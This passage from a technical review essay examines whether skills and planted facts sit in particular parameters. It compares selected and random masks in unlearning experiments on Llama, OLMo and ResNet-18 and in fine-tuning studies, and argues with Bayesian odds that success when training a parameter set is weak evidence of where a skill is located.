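| Objective | Llama, planted vectors | Llama, other vectors | OLMo, planted vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The planted vectors scored higher in four of the eight comparisons and the other vectors in the remaining four, never by more than 0.007. Scores varied by 0.011 to 0.030 across seeds, so the comparisons could have missed a small advantage for the true location, but the choice of objective mattered far more. A second measure, the quality of forgetting when the model has lost 5% of its general usefulness, also showed no significant difference, and all sixteen p-values were above 0.3.

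Lee and colleagues conclude that the set of parameters to modify is "not strictly determined". Even when a correct set exists, a random one can therefore do as well.

They then ran a test in which location was more likely to matter. The four objectives mostly act on the model's answers, and many different weights can produce the same answers. So they trained the vectors to reproduce the output of every feed-forward layer in the target model from step 1. The other vectors did this about as well as the planted ones.

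The formula for the layer suggests why, although this argument is not in the paper. Suppose that planting changed each vector in the set $T$ by $\Delta_i$. To cancel the effect, the vectors in another set $R$ need changes $\delta_j$ such that

$$\sum_{j\in R} m_j(x)\,\delta_j\approx-\sum_{i\in T} m_i(x)\,\Delta_i$$

on the questions that matter. Any large group of neurons that are active on those questions can help to satisfy this. The groups here are large. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 value vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of its 32 layers, so 10% of them comes to about 188 million parameters, or 2.3% of the model.

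In the runs that trained other vectors, the planted vectors stayed frozen, so the facts were still in the model, masked by the other vectors. Undoing the changes to the other vectors would restore the facts. Extraction strength and layer outputs can't detect this. The experiment therefore shows that location made no difference to what the model produced, but not that the two kinds of removal are equally permanent.

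Lee and colleagues also point out that planting is artificial, since ordinary training updates every parameter. They chose 10% because training that share of the parameters worked about as well as training the whole model, so they hoped the result would carry over to ordinary training.

Random vectors also did at least as well as selected ones in a test without planting. Lee and colleagues used NPO to unlearn with either a random 10% of value vectors or the top 10% chosen by each of three published localization methods. On OLMo, the random vectors scored 0.582 and the selected ones 0.508 to 0.542. On Llama, the random vectors scored 0.529 and the selected ones 0.491 to 0.525. Two of the methods were originally used to select units other than value vectors, so Lee and colleagues also tested one of them, WAGLE, in its original form, which selects individual weights. WAGLE scored 0.532 and random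 weights scored 0.536.

### Replacing the mask in SalUn

*SalUn* (2023) is a widely used method for making image classifiers forget selected training images. It computes the gradient of the loss on those images and trains only the parameters with the largest gradients. During training, those images get random wrong labels, while the rest keep their correct labels.

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, replaced SalUn's mask and kept everything else the same. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and made it forget one class at a time, for ten classes and three seeds per dataset. The masks covered 50% of the parameters, and every version ran for ten epochs at the same learning rate.

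With SalUn's mask, a random mask or no mask, the network stopped recognising the forgotten class altogether. Habbati and colleagues were more interested in whether the class survived inside the network. They averaged the internal features of five images from the forgotten class and counted how many of its other images were closer to that average than to the average of any other class. They call this prototype recovery, and a lower figure means more thorough forgetting:

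| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Mask of highest Fisher information | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a statistical test showed that the masks differed by less than five points, a margin Habbati and colleagues had set in advance. On CIFAR-100, the recovery scores varied too much between classes to determine whether SalUn's mask matched a random one. A simple classifier trained on the network's features gave a more stable measure, which differed by at most 0.6 points between SalUn's mask, the random mask and no mask on either dataset.

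Every version used SalUn's default learning rate, so the random mask was not tuned separately. This matters less than it did for Zhang and colleagues' 1% masks. By the step-size rule, a random half of the parameters needs only about twice the usual rate, and any handicap from the untuned rate would have hurt the random mask, which still matched SalUn's. A bigger limitation is that no version removed the class from the features on CIFAR-10, so the experiment compares masks only within a method that fails at this deeper unlearning.

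Habbati and colleagues explain the match by where the gradient is concentrated. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of its squared norm is in the classifier and the last two of the network's four main stages, so they argue that every mask ends up acting on the same late layers. But by the standard dimensions of ResNet-18, those layers also hold about 94% of the parameters. A gradient spread evenly over the network would have a similar share there, and a random mask would also put about 94% of its trainable weights there.

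In their most informative test, they moved the mask, freezing the last stage and the classifier and training only the other 24.8% of the parameters. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. On CIFAR-100, however, prototype recovery was 59.0%, compared with 25.5% for SalUn's mask. So the choice of layers had little effect on the network's answers but a large effect on how its features were arranged.

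### Resetting the selected weights

*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) used the same network and CIFAR-10 images and found that it does matter which parameters are selected. Deletion by Example Localization (DEL) scores each parameter by the size of its weight times its gradient on the examples to be forgotten. It averages the highest scores within each channel (a group of weights that produce one output) and selects whole channels until it reaches the size limit. Then it resets the selected weights and fine-tunes them, along with the classifier, on the data to be kept.

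They judged each method by how closely its accuracy matched that of a retrained model. In one test, the network had to forget some of the training images from two classes. With 30% of the parameters changed, DEL's accuracy on the forgotten images was within 0.4 points of the retrained model's, compared with 2.8 points for SalUn. On new images, DEL was 2.2 points less accurate than the retrained model, and SalUn was 4.6 points less accurate.

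Their random control was stricter than most. For each selected mask, they drew a random one with the same number of parameters in each layer, choosing whole channels at random if the selected mask did. All the masks covered 16% of the parameters, and all the runs used DEL's reset and fine-tuning. The table gives the distance from the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten examples, in points:

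| Selection rule | Selected mask | Random mask with the same layer counts |
|---|---|---|
| CritMem, an earlier method that selects channels | 13.3 | 18.6 |
| SalUn's rule, largest gradients | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| DEL's rule | 2.9 | 8.6 |

Selected masks came 5 to 6 points closer in every row, several times the reported spread of about one point. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues write that localized unlearning works "beyond doubt" because it finds the critical parameters. But part of the gain comes from choosing layers and channels, since the random mask with DEL's layer counts did about as well as SalUn's selected weights. The researchers tuned hyperparameters separately for each selection rule and size. If a random mask reused the settings of the mask it was drawn to match, the comparison would favour the selected mask.

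SalUn's rule thus beats random choice by five points here but had no advantage in Habbati and colleagues' experiment. Mask size probably doesn't explain the difference, since Habbati and colleagues tried masks from 10% to 70% on three classes of CIFAR-10 and saw no consistent advantage for selection. The difference more likely comes from how each method produces forgetting. SalUn trains on wrong labels, so the loss pushes whatever weights are trainable towards forgetting, and a random half of the network is enough for this to work. DEL fine-tunes only on data to be kept, so most of the forgetting has to come from the reset. Knowledge in weights that the mask missed remains, and nothing pushes the other weights to counteract it. Resetting resembles copying in this respect, and random sets did badly there too. Running DEL's random masks with a loss that penalises remembering would test this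 explanation.

### Personal data in random masks

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) plants facts in individual weights and then measures whether unlearning methods change those weights. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) had also planted text in chosen neurons, but did not use it to test unlearning. *LACUNA* continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with details about 1,200 invented people. The people were divided into six groups, and each group was given its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. Text about a person updated only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text updated all the weights. Three groups contained the people to forget, and the other three the people to remember.

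Planting the personal data required fairly large masks. With 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the data well enough to use, although Xu and Zhang had matched full fine-tuning on language tasks with random masks of 0.1%. Driving-licence numbers are arbitrary, so the model has to store each one separately. Li and colleagues similarly found that a network needed far more random directions to fit shuffled labels than to learn the correct ones. The smaller masks may also have needed a higher learning rate.

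Boglioni and colleagues tested three published methods. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, can change any weight, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex first choose which parts of the model to change. The researchers compared these with OracleGrad, which is given the planted location and trains only there. OracleGrad raises the loss on data about the people to forget and lowers it on data about the people to remember.

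They scored location by the chance that a randomly chosen planted weight shows more sign of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight from outside the mask, so 0.5 is guessing. They measured that sign in several ways and used the most favourable one for each method. For email addresses in the smaller model, AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.500, SimNPO 0.515 and OracleGrad 0.915. Yet after SimNPO the model reproduced only 18% of the tokens in the answers it was meant to forget, against 63% after AlphaEdit, 37% after MemFlex and 2% after OracleGrad. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, a method can remove most of the answers while barely favouring the weights that hold them.

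LACUNA also tests whether unlearning lasts, which Lee and colleagues' measures do not. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on data about other people, then questioned them 200 times about each of the 100 forgotten people. OracleGrad leaked the email addresses of the fewest people, but it did no better than SimNPO for phone and licence numbers. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5.

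Boglioni and colleagues tuned each method on separate people, but they did not include a random control. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its loss as well as its location, and it changes at most 15% of the maskable weights, so its advantage could come from any of these three differences. Testing the effect of location would require applying OracleGrad's loss to a random 15% of the weights, drawn from the 70% that hold no planted data, with a separate learning rate search. If Lee and colleagues' result carries over, this control should remove the answers about as well as OracleGrad does. However, it would leave the weights that hold the planted data unchanged, so the data might return more easily after further fine-tuning.

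## Whether a sufficient set of parameters shows where a skill is

Lee and colleagues knew where their planted facts were. After ordinary fine-tuning, researchers have to infer a location from experiments. One tempting inference is that if training a small set of parameters is enough to learn a skill, the skill must be in that set. The argument against it has four steps:

1. A localization claim says that one set of parameters is special among sets of its size.
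2. The evidence for the claim is that the set has training sufficiency, meaning that training it alone gets about the result of full fine-tuning.
3. Most random sets of that size have training sufficiency too.
4. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a set is special does not favour the claim that it is.

If all four are true, training sufficiency alone cannot locate a skill.

Several researchers have made parts of this argument. Panigrahi and colleagues write that methods which retrain part of a network "do not give insight into where the skills existed" after ordinary fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues suggest that localized unlearning may fail because there is no "uniquely responsible parameter region". Adewuyi and colleagues write in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* that the near-zero overlap between their successful masks "rules out the existence of a single privileged subnetwork".

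The closest parallel is model editing, which changes a fact that a language model has learned by altering a few of its weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) cites 14 studies that checked a proposed location by editing the model there and seeing whether its behaviour changed, and calls this check reasonable but incomplete. A successful edit does not show that editing works better where the evidence for a location is stronger, that the change had to be made there, or that no other place would have been better. Training the model at the proposed location, instead of editing it there, leaves the same questions open.

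### What the claim says about other sets

Not all work on localization makes the strong claim in the first step. Panigrahi and colleagues define a good region as a tiny one that keeps most of the skill when copied. This definition doesn't compare regions, so two regions with no parameters in common could both meet it. Read this way, a region is a compact summary of what fine-tuning did, and the success of random masks doesn't undermine it. But Panigrahi and colleagues also describe the region as "responsible for" the model's performance, and they compare it with random regions and with regions for other tasks. Those comparisons only matter if the region is supposed to be better than the alternatives.

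If a skill has one location, different data about the same skill should lead to the same parameters. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tests this for the claim that a small region of weights keeps a chat model's answers safe. The researchers identified safety regions from ten datasets and measured the overlap as the number of shared weights divided by the number in any of the regions. A single well-defined region would give 1, but the measured values ranged from 0.28 to 0.72.

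The overlap is far from 1 but also far above chance, since two random sets of 1% of the weights would score about 0.005. The methods therefore find similar weights each time, but some of the agreement comes from weights that matter for everything the model does. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap for one method fell from 0.29 to 0.18 after the researchers removed weights that were also among the most important for ordinary ability. These results count against a safety region with exact boundaries, but they would fit one with blurred edges.

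### Evidence that goes beyond sufficiency

Researchers rarely claim to have located a skill only because training a particular set of parameters was enough to learn it. Mukherjee and colleagues retrained only the weights that reinforcement learning had visibly changed. They matched the original score and also ended with nearly the same weights. Retraining with a random mask could not have reproduced those weights, because the mask would have frozen most of the ones that moved in the first run. The match in weights therefore distinguishes their set from a random one, but it supports only the claim that the first run made its visible changes in this set, which was already true because they chose the set that way.

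They also found that the changes were spread about evenly over the layers, and took this to suggest that recovering the model's behaviour "requires updating all layers". "Requires" is too strong, because a run that changed every layer may not have needed to. In the 20-mask study, training only the first or only the last layer did worse than training a random 1% of the model, which is some evidence that more than one layer is needed, but not that all of them are.

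Panigrahi and colleagues have a different kind of extra evidence. After retraining only their learned region, they measured *calibration error*, the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and how often it is right. These are the errors on QNLI:

| Method | Share of the model trained | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 10.2 |
| Bias terms only | about 0.1% | 8.1 |
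| Learned region, retrained | 0.01% | 2.0 |

They conclude that the region is "in some sense, fundamentally suited to the task". Its good score alone does not support this, because the bias terms scored about as well. Its lower calibration error might, but the region is also about ten times smaller than the set of bias terms, and a model that can change less may simply become less overconfident. Retraining a random 0.01% of the parameters and measuring the calibration error would separate the two explanations, but they do not report doing so.

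### How much one success is worth

How much a successful training run supports a localization claim depends on how often random sets succeed. Let $q$ be the share of random sets of a given size that pass the training test. A selected set that is no different from a random one passes with probability $q$, and a special set passes with probability at most 1. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after a pass}\ \le\ \text{odds before}\times\frac{1}{q}$$

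where the odds are those that the set is special. If every random set passes, the factor is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Adewuyi and colleagues report that 20 random 1% masks out of 20 succeeded. If the true success rate were below 0.86, a run of 20 successes would happen less than 5% of the time, because

$$0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.86$$

With 95% confidence, $q$ is at least 0.86, so a selected mask's success can favour the claim by a factor of at most about 1.16. That would raise a 10% prior probability that the selected mask is special to no more than 11.4%. The paper is inconsistent about the count, but even if two of the 20 had failed, the lower bound on $q$ would be 0.72 and the largest possible factor 1.39, which is still weak evidence.

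The number of random sets matters a great deal when there are few of them:

| Random sets trained, all of which pass | 95% lower bound on $q$ | Largest factor in favour of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

If an experiment tests no random sets, it puts no limit on the factor, and readers have to guess $q$. Mukherjee and colleagues' retraining experiment tested none. In their mathematics run, the retrained set was about 20% of the model, 20 times the share in Adewuyi and colleagues' masks, so most random sets of that size would probably pass as well. But Mukherjee and colleagues used larger models and different algorithms, and nobody has measured how often random sets pass in that setting.

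The value of $q$ also depends on the pass mark. With a lenient mark, more random sets pass and each pass is less informative. Comparing scores directly avoids this problem. If a selected set scores higher than 20 random ones, that is evidence that it trains better than most random sets. This is a different claim from training sufficiency and needs different evidence.

Random masks failed in the Fisher study by Zhang and colleagues. With 0.1% of the parameters trainable and a pass mark of 80% of the gain from full fine-tuning, the Fisher mask passed with 85%, while the two random masks averaged 4%. The count of two failures out of two is compatible with a $q$ as high as 0.78, so a pass by a special set would be evidence by a factor of at least 1.3. The scores are much stronger evidence than the count. Both random masks scored about 27 points below the Fisher mask and within a point of each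 other, so a random mask of that size would almost never pass under that recipe.

Here a large factor is justified, and the Fisher mask is special in some way. But the learning rate was probably far too low for random masks. At a suitable rate, $q$ might be close to 1, as it was in the 20-mask study, and the factor would shrink to almost nothing. So each value of $q$ applies only to one combination of model, task, mask size and training recipe.

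### Where random sets fail

Most random sets therefore pass only in some conditions. Random masks of 0.01% of the parameters fell well behind full fine-tuning on a reading task once OPT-1.3b had 27,300 training examples instead of 1,000. They also failed in reinforcement learning with small Qwen models, and random masks of 1% to 2% were too small to memorise invented people's personal details. Adewuyi and colleagues also point to an earlier study of image networks in which random sparse networks did worse than carefully pruned ones.

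Kowsher and colleagues trained a random 10% of each weight matrix in RoBERTa, redrawing the masks during training, and report strong accuracy on GLUE. To explain this, they argue that in a balanced weight matrix a random mask overlaps, on average, as much with the directions a task needs as any other mask of its size. If that were true of every mask, no selected mask could do better than a random one.

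A random 10% of the parameters holds, on average, 10% of any quantity summed over the parameters, however unevenly they share it. So this average doesn't show that the quantity is spread evenly, and a chosen 10% can hold much more. In the model that Zhang and colleagues studied, 0.05% of the parameters held roughly 80% of the diagonal Fisher information.

Where random sets fail, the four-step argument does not apply, and a selected set's success is evidence about that set. It still doesn't show that the skill is there, because a larger random set may also succeed, in which case selection has only reduced the number of parameters needed. In the Fisher study, a Fisher mask of 0.05% scored 49.65 on MATH-500, while random masks of 5% averaged 47.59. At that learning rate, selecting by Fisher information reduced the number of parameters needed roughly a hundredfold.

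### Sets that learn faster or change less

The Fisher study is the best evidence that a skill may be located in the parameters where it can be learned faster or with smaller changes, but the study's selection score does not depend on the skill. Diagonal Fisher information depends on the model and the prompts, not on the reward. If Zhang and colleagues had rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, their method would have selected the same initial mask. It finds the parameters to which the model's answers are most sensitive, and these are good places from which to change the answers in any direction.

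Sensitivity also depends on how a network divides its calculations among weights. Suppose that an output is an input of 1 multiplied by a weight $w$ and then by a weight $u$:

| Version | $w$ | $u$ | Output | Gradient for $w$ | Gradient for $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rescaled | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The two versions give the same output for every input, so a skill can hardly have moved from one weight to the other. But a score based on squared gradients picks $u$ in the first version and $w$ in the second. An attention layer multiplies its value and output matrices in the same way, so one could rescale a real language model like this too. This example, which is not from the Fisher study, agrees with the rotation experiment of Zhu and colleagues, in which the overlap between runs disappeared although the model's outputs stayed the same.

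Efficiency may still partly indicate where a skill is. One way to test this would be to build Fisher masks of equal size from mathematics prompts and from programming prompts, then train each mask on both tasks. If each mask worked best on its own task, the score would reflect something specific to the skill. If both masks worked equally well on both tasks, the score would reflect how easy parameters are to use in general. Zhang and colleagues leave tests on several tasks to future work.

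Claims about smaller changes need care, because a method can look precise simply by doing less. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) describes such a case with Gemma-2-9B. It compares an adjustment to every layer with switching off selected features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. At the default settings, switching off features seemed to harm general knowledge less, but it also changed the target behaviour less. In a stronger version that switched off 3,200 features, the model's text lost coherence. The paper concludes that such raw comparisons mix up the strength of the effect, the size of the change and the quality of the output. A comparison of masks has the same problem unless the masks reach the same gain.

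### Many sets that share one property

Another reply is that many sets may work without every set working, and the ones that work may have something in common. In the ten-block problem, a mask of ten parameters passes only if it includes one parameter from each block, which happens for about one in 2,600 random masks. Still, $10^{20}$ masks pass, and any one of them has no parameters in common with many of the others. The experiment has therefore found a rule that successful sets obey, but the ten chosen positions should not be read as the location of the solution.

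This is why the third step has to be about the share of random sets that succeed, not their number. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that the number of workable masks grows combinatorially, and for their 0.5B model it surely does. The number of ways to choose 1% of 490 million parameters has about 12 million digits. If only one mask in a trillion worked, the number of working masks would still have about 12 million digits. So a random mask could fail nearly every time even if an enormous number of masks work. The 20 successes show that the share is high.

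By design, each mask takes 1% of every weight matrix. The skill could therefore be located in particular layers even though every evenly spread mask succeeds. Testing this would require masks that leave out whole layers, with different masks leaving out different layers.

### Skills that are local in the model's activity

Different sets of weights can also produce the same internal features. A skill might then be local in the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text, even if no particular weights are special. Lee and colleagues' experiment gives this idea some support. Training other value vectors worked about as well as training the ones that held the planted facts when the goal was to match the layer outputs of a model that had never seen those facts.

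A skill can have an exact location even if training with random masks succeeds. Suppose that a skill consists entirely of one neuron becoming more active on mathematics problems, and that the neuron has 4,096 incoming weights. A random 1% mask includes about 41 of them, and the chance that it includes none is about one in $10^{18}$. Training with practically any random mask could therefore produce the skill, and all 20 masks would succeed.

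With a 0.01% mask, about two thirds of such neurons would have no trainable incoming weight in that matrix, so training could affect them only through other layers. This might be part of why random masks fail at around that size, but nobody has tested it.

The reply succeeds only by giving up the claim about weights. If a skill is in one neuron, a list of 1% of the model's weights describes its location poorly, and training those weights successfully does not identify the neuron. Researchers would have to examine the activity directly. Adewuyi and colleagues compared the scores of their 20 models but not their activations, so it is unknown whether the models work similarly inside.

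### Skills that the pretrained model already has

Fine-tuning may only switch on an ability that the model already gained in pretraining. Morris and colleagues suspected this of their results from training 13 parameters, and Gan and Isola's experiments with random changes also suggest it. The skill could then have a definite location among the frozen weights, while the trained weights only control whether the model uses it. Nearly any set of weights might be able to do that, which would explain why random sets succeed. A set could then be sufficient without holding any of the skill, so its sufficiency would not show where the skill is.

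*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) tested subnetworks of BERT by removing the other parts, including whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. This is a more severe test than freezing those parts, because frozen weights still contribute to the output. Subnetworks that the selection method rated good matched the full model, and even those it rated bad reached fairly strong scores after fine-tuning. The good subnetworks also differed from one fine-tuning run to the next. The researchers suggest that most of pretrained BERT is potentially useful for fine-tuning, and that its success may owe more to how easily the model trains than to specific linguistic knowledge.

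Adewuyi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their masks, that pretraining "delocalizes" knowledge across the parameters. Their experiment can't show this because all their runs start from pretrained models, with no untrained model for comparison. Random masks also show where training can make a change, which may not be where the model stores its knowledge.

Random masks can also succeed when the model has no existing ability to switch on. Retault and Berreby taught SmolLM2 to read digits, which it could not do before, by training a random 3.46% of its weights. The smallest successful masks in other experiments trained a much smaller share, so new skills may need larger random sets. If so, the four-step argument would apply to new skills only at those larger sizes.

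### What the argument leaves open

Random masks give strong evidence that no particular weights have to be trainable for a model to learn a skill. The 20 masks almost certainly have no weight in common, so no single weight is required, and neither is any larger set as a whole. Adewuyi and colleagues are right to reject a privileged subnetwork in this sense. Their result does not rule out that some set of weights learns faster than others, or that a skill ends up in one place after ordinary fine-tuning.

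Retraining a set of parameters with the rest of the model frozen cannot confirm where a skill is, because full fine-tuning may have relied on a different set. A random mask's success is also little evidence of where full fine-tuning put the skill, because the mask forced the model to learn it in the parameters left trainable. A skill could therefore have a clear location after full fine-tuning and still be learnable in almost any other set of parameters.

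Evidence from copying fine-tuned values into the original model avoids this problem because it uses the finished run. A success is informative because copying can fail, as it did when Panigrahi and colleagues tried random regions and the bias terms. It is still hard to turn a success into a factor like the 1.16 above, because that requires knowing how often the same search succeeds when a skill is spread out, and nobody has measured that.

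Their model trained on eight tasks gives more specific evidence. When they merged the regions for a group of tasks and copied the result into the pretrained model, it kept around 70% of the accuracy gain on those tasks and on related ones, but not on the others. A region that merely contained generally useful weights would have helped the other tasks too. Ten further gradient steps raised the share to around 80%. Both figures are shares of the gain, so they are a stricter measure than the 95% of the final score they report for single tasks.

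Their continual-learning result is weaker evidence of where a skill is than it looks. They trained RoBERTa-base on QNLI, then on news topics, then on film reviews. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on QNLI fell from 88.0% to 67.5%. When they trained each task only in its own region, leaving out positions that earlier tasks had used, it fell only to 86.5%. But to test an earlier task, they reset the later tasks' regions to their pretrained values, which restores the model as it was before the later training. Any non-overlapping masks, including random ones, would protect earlier tasks in the same way if they were large enough to learn the tasks.
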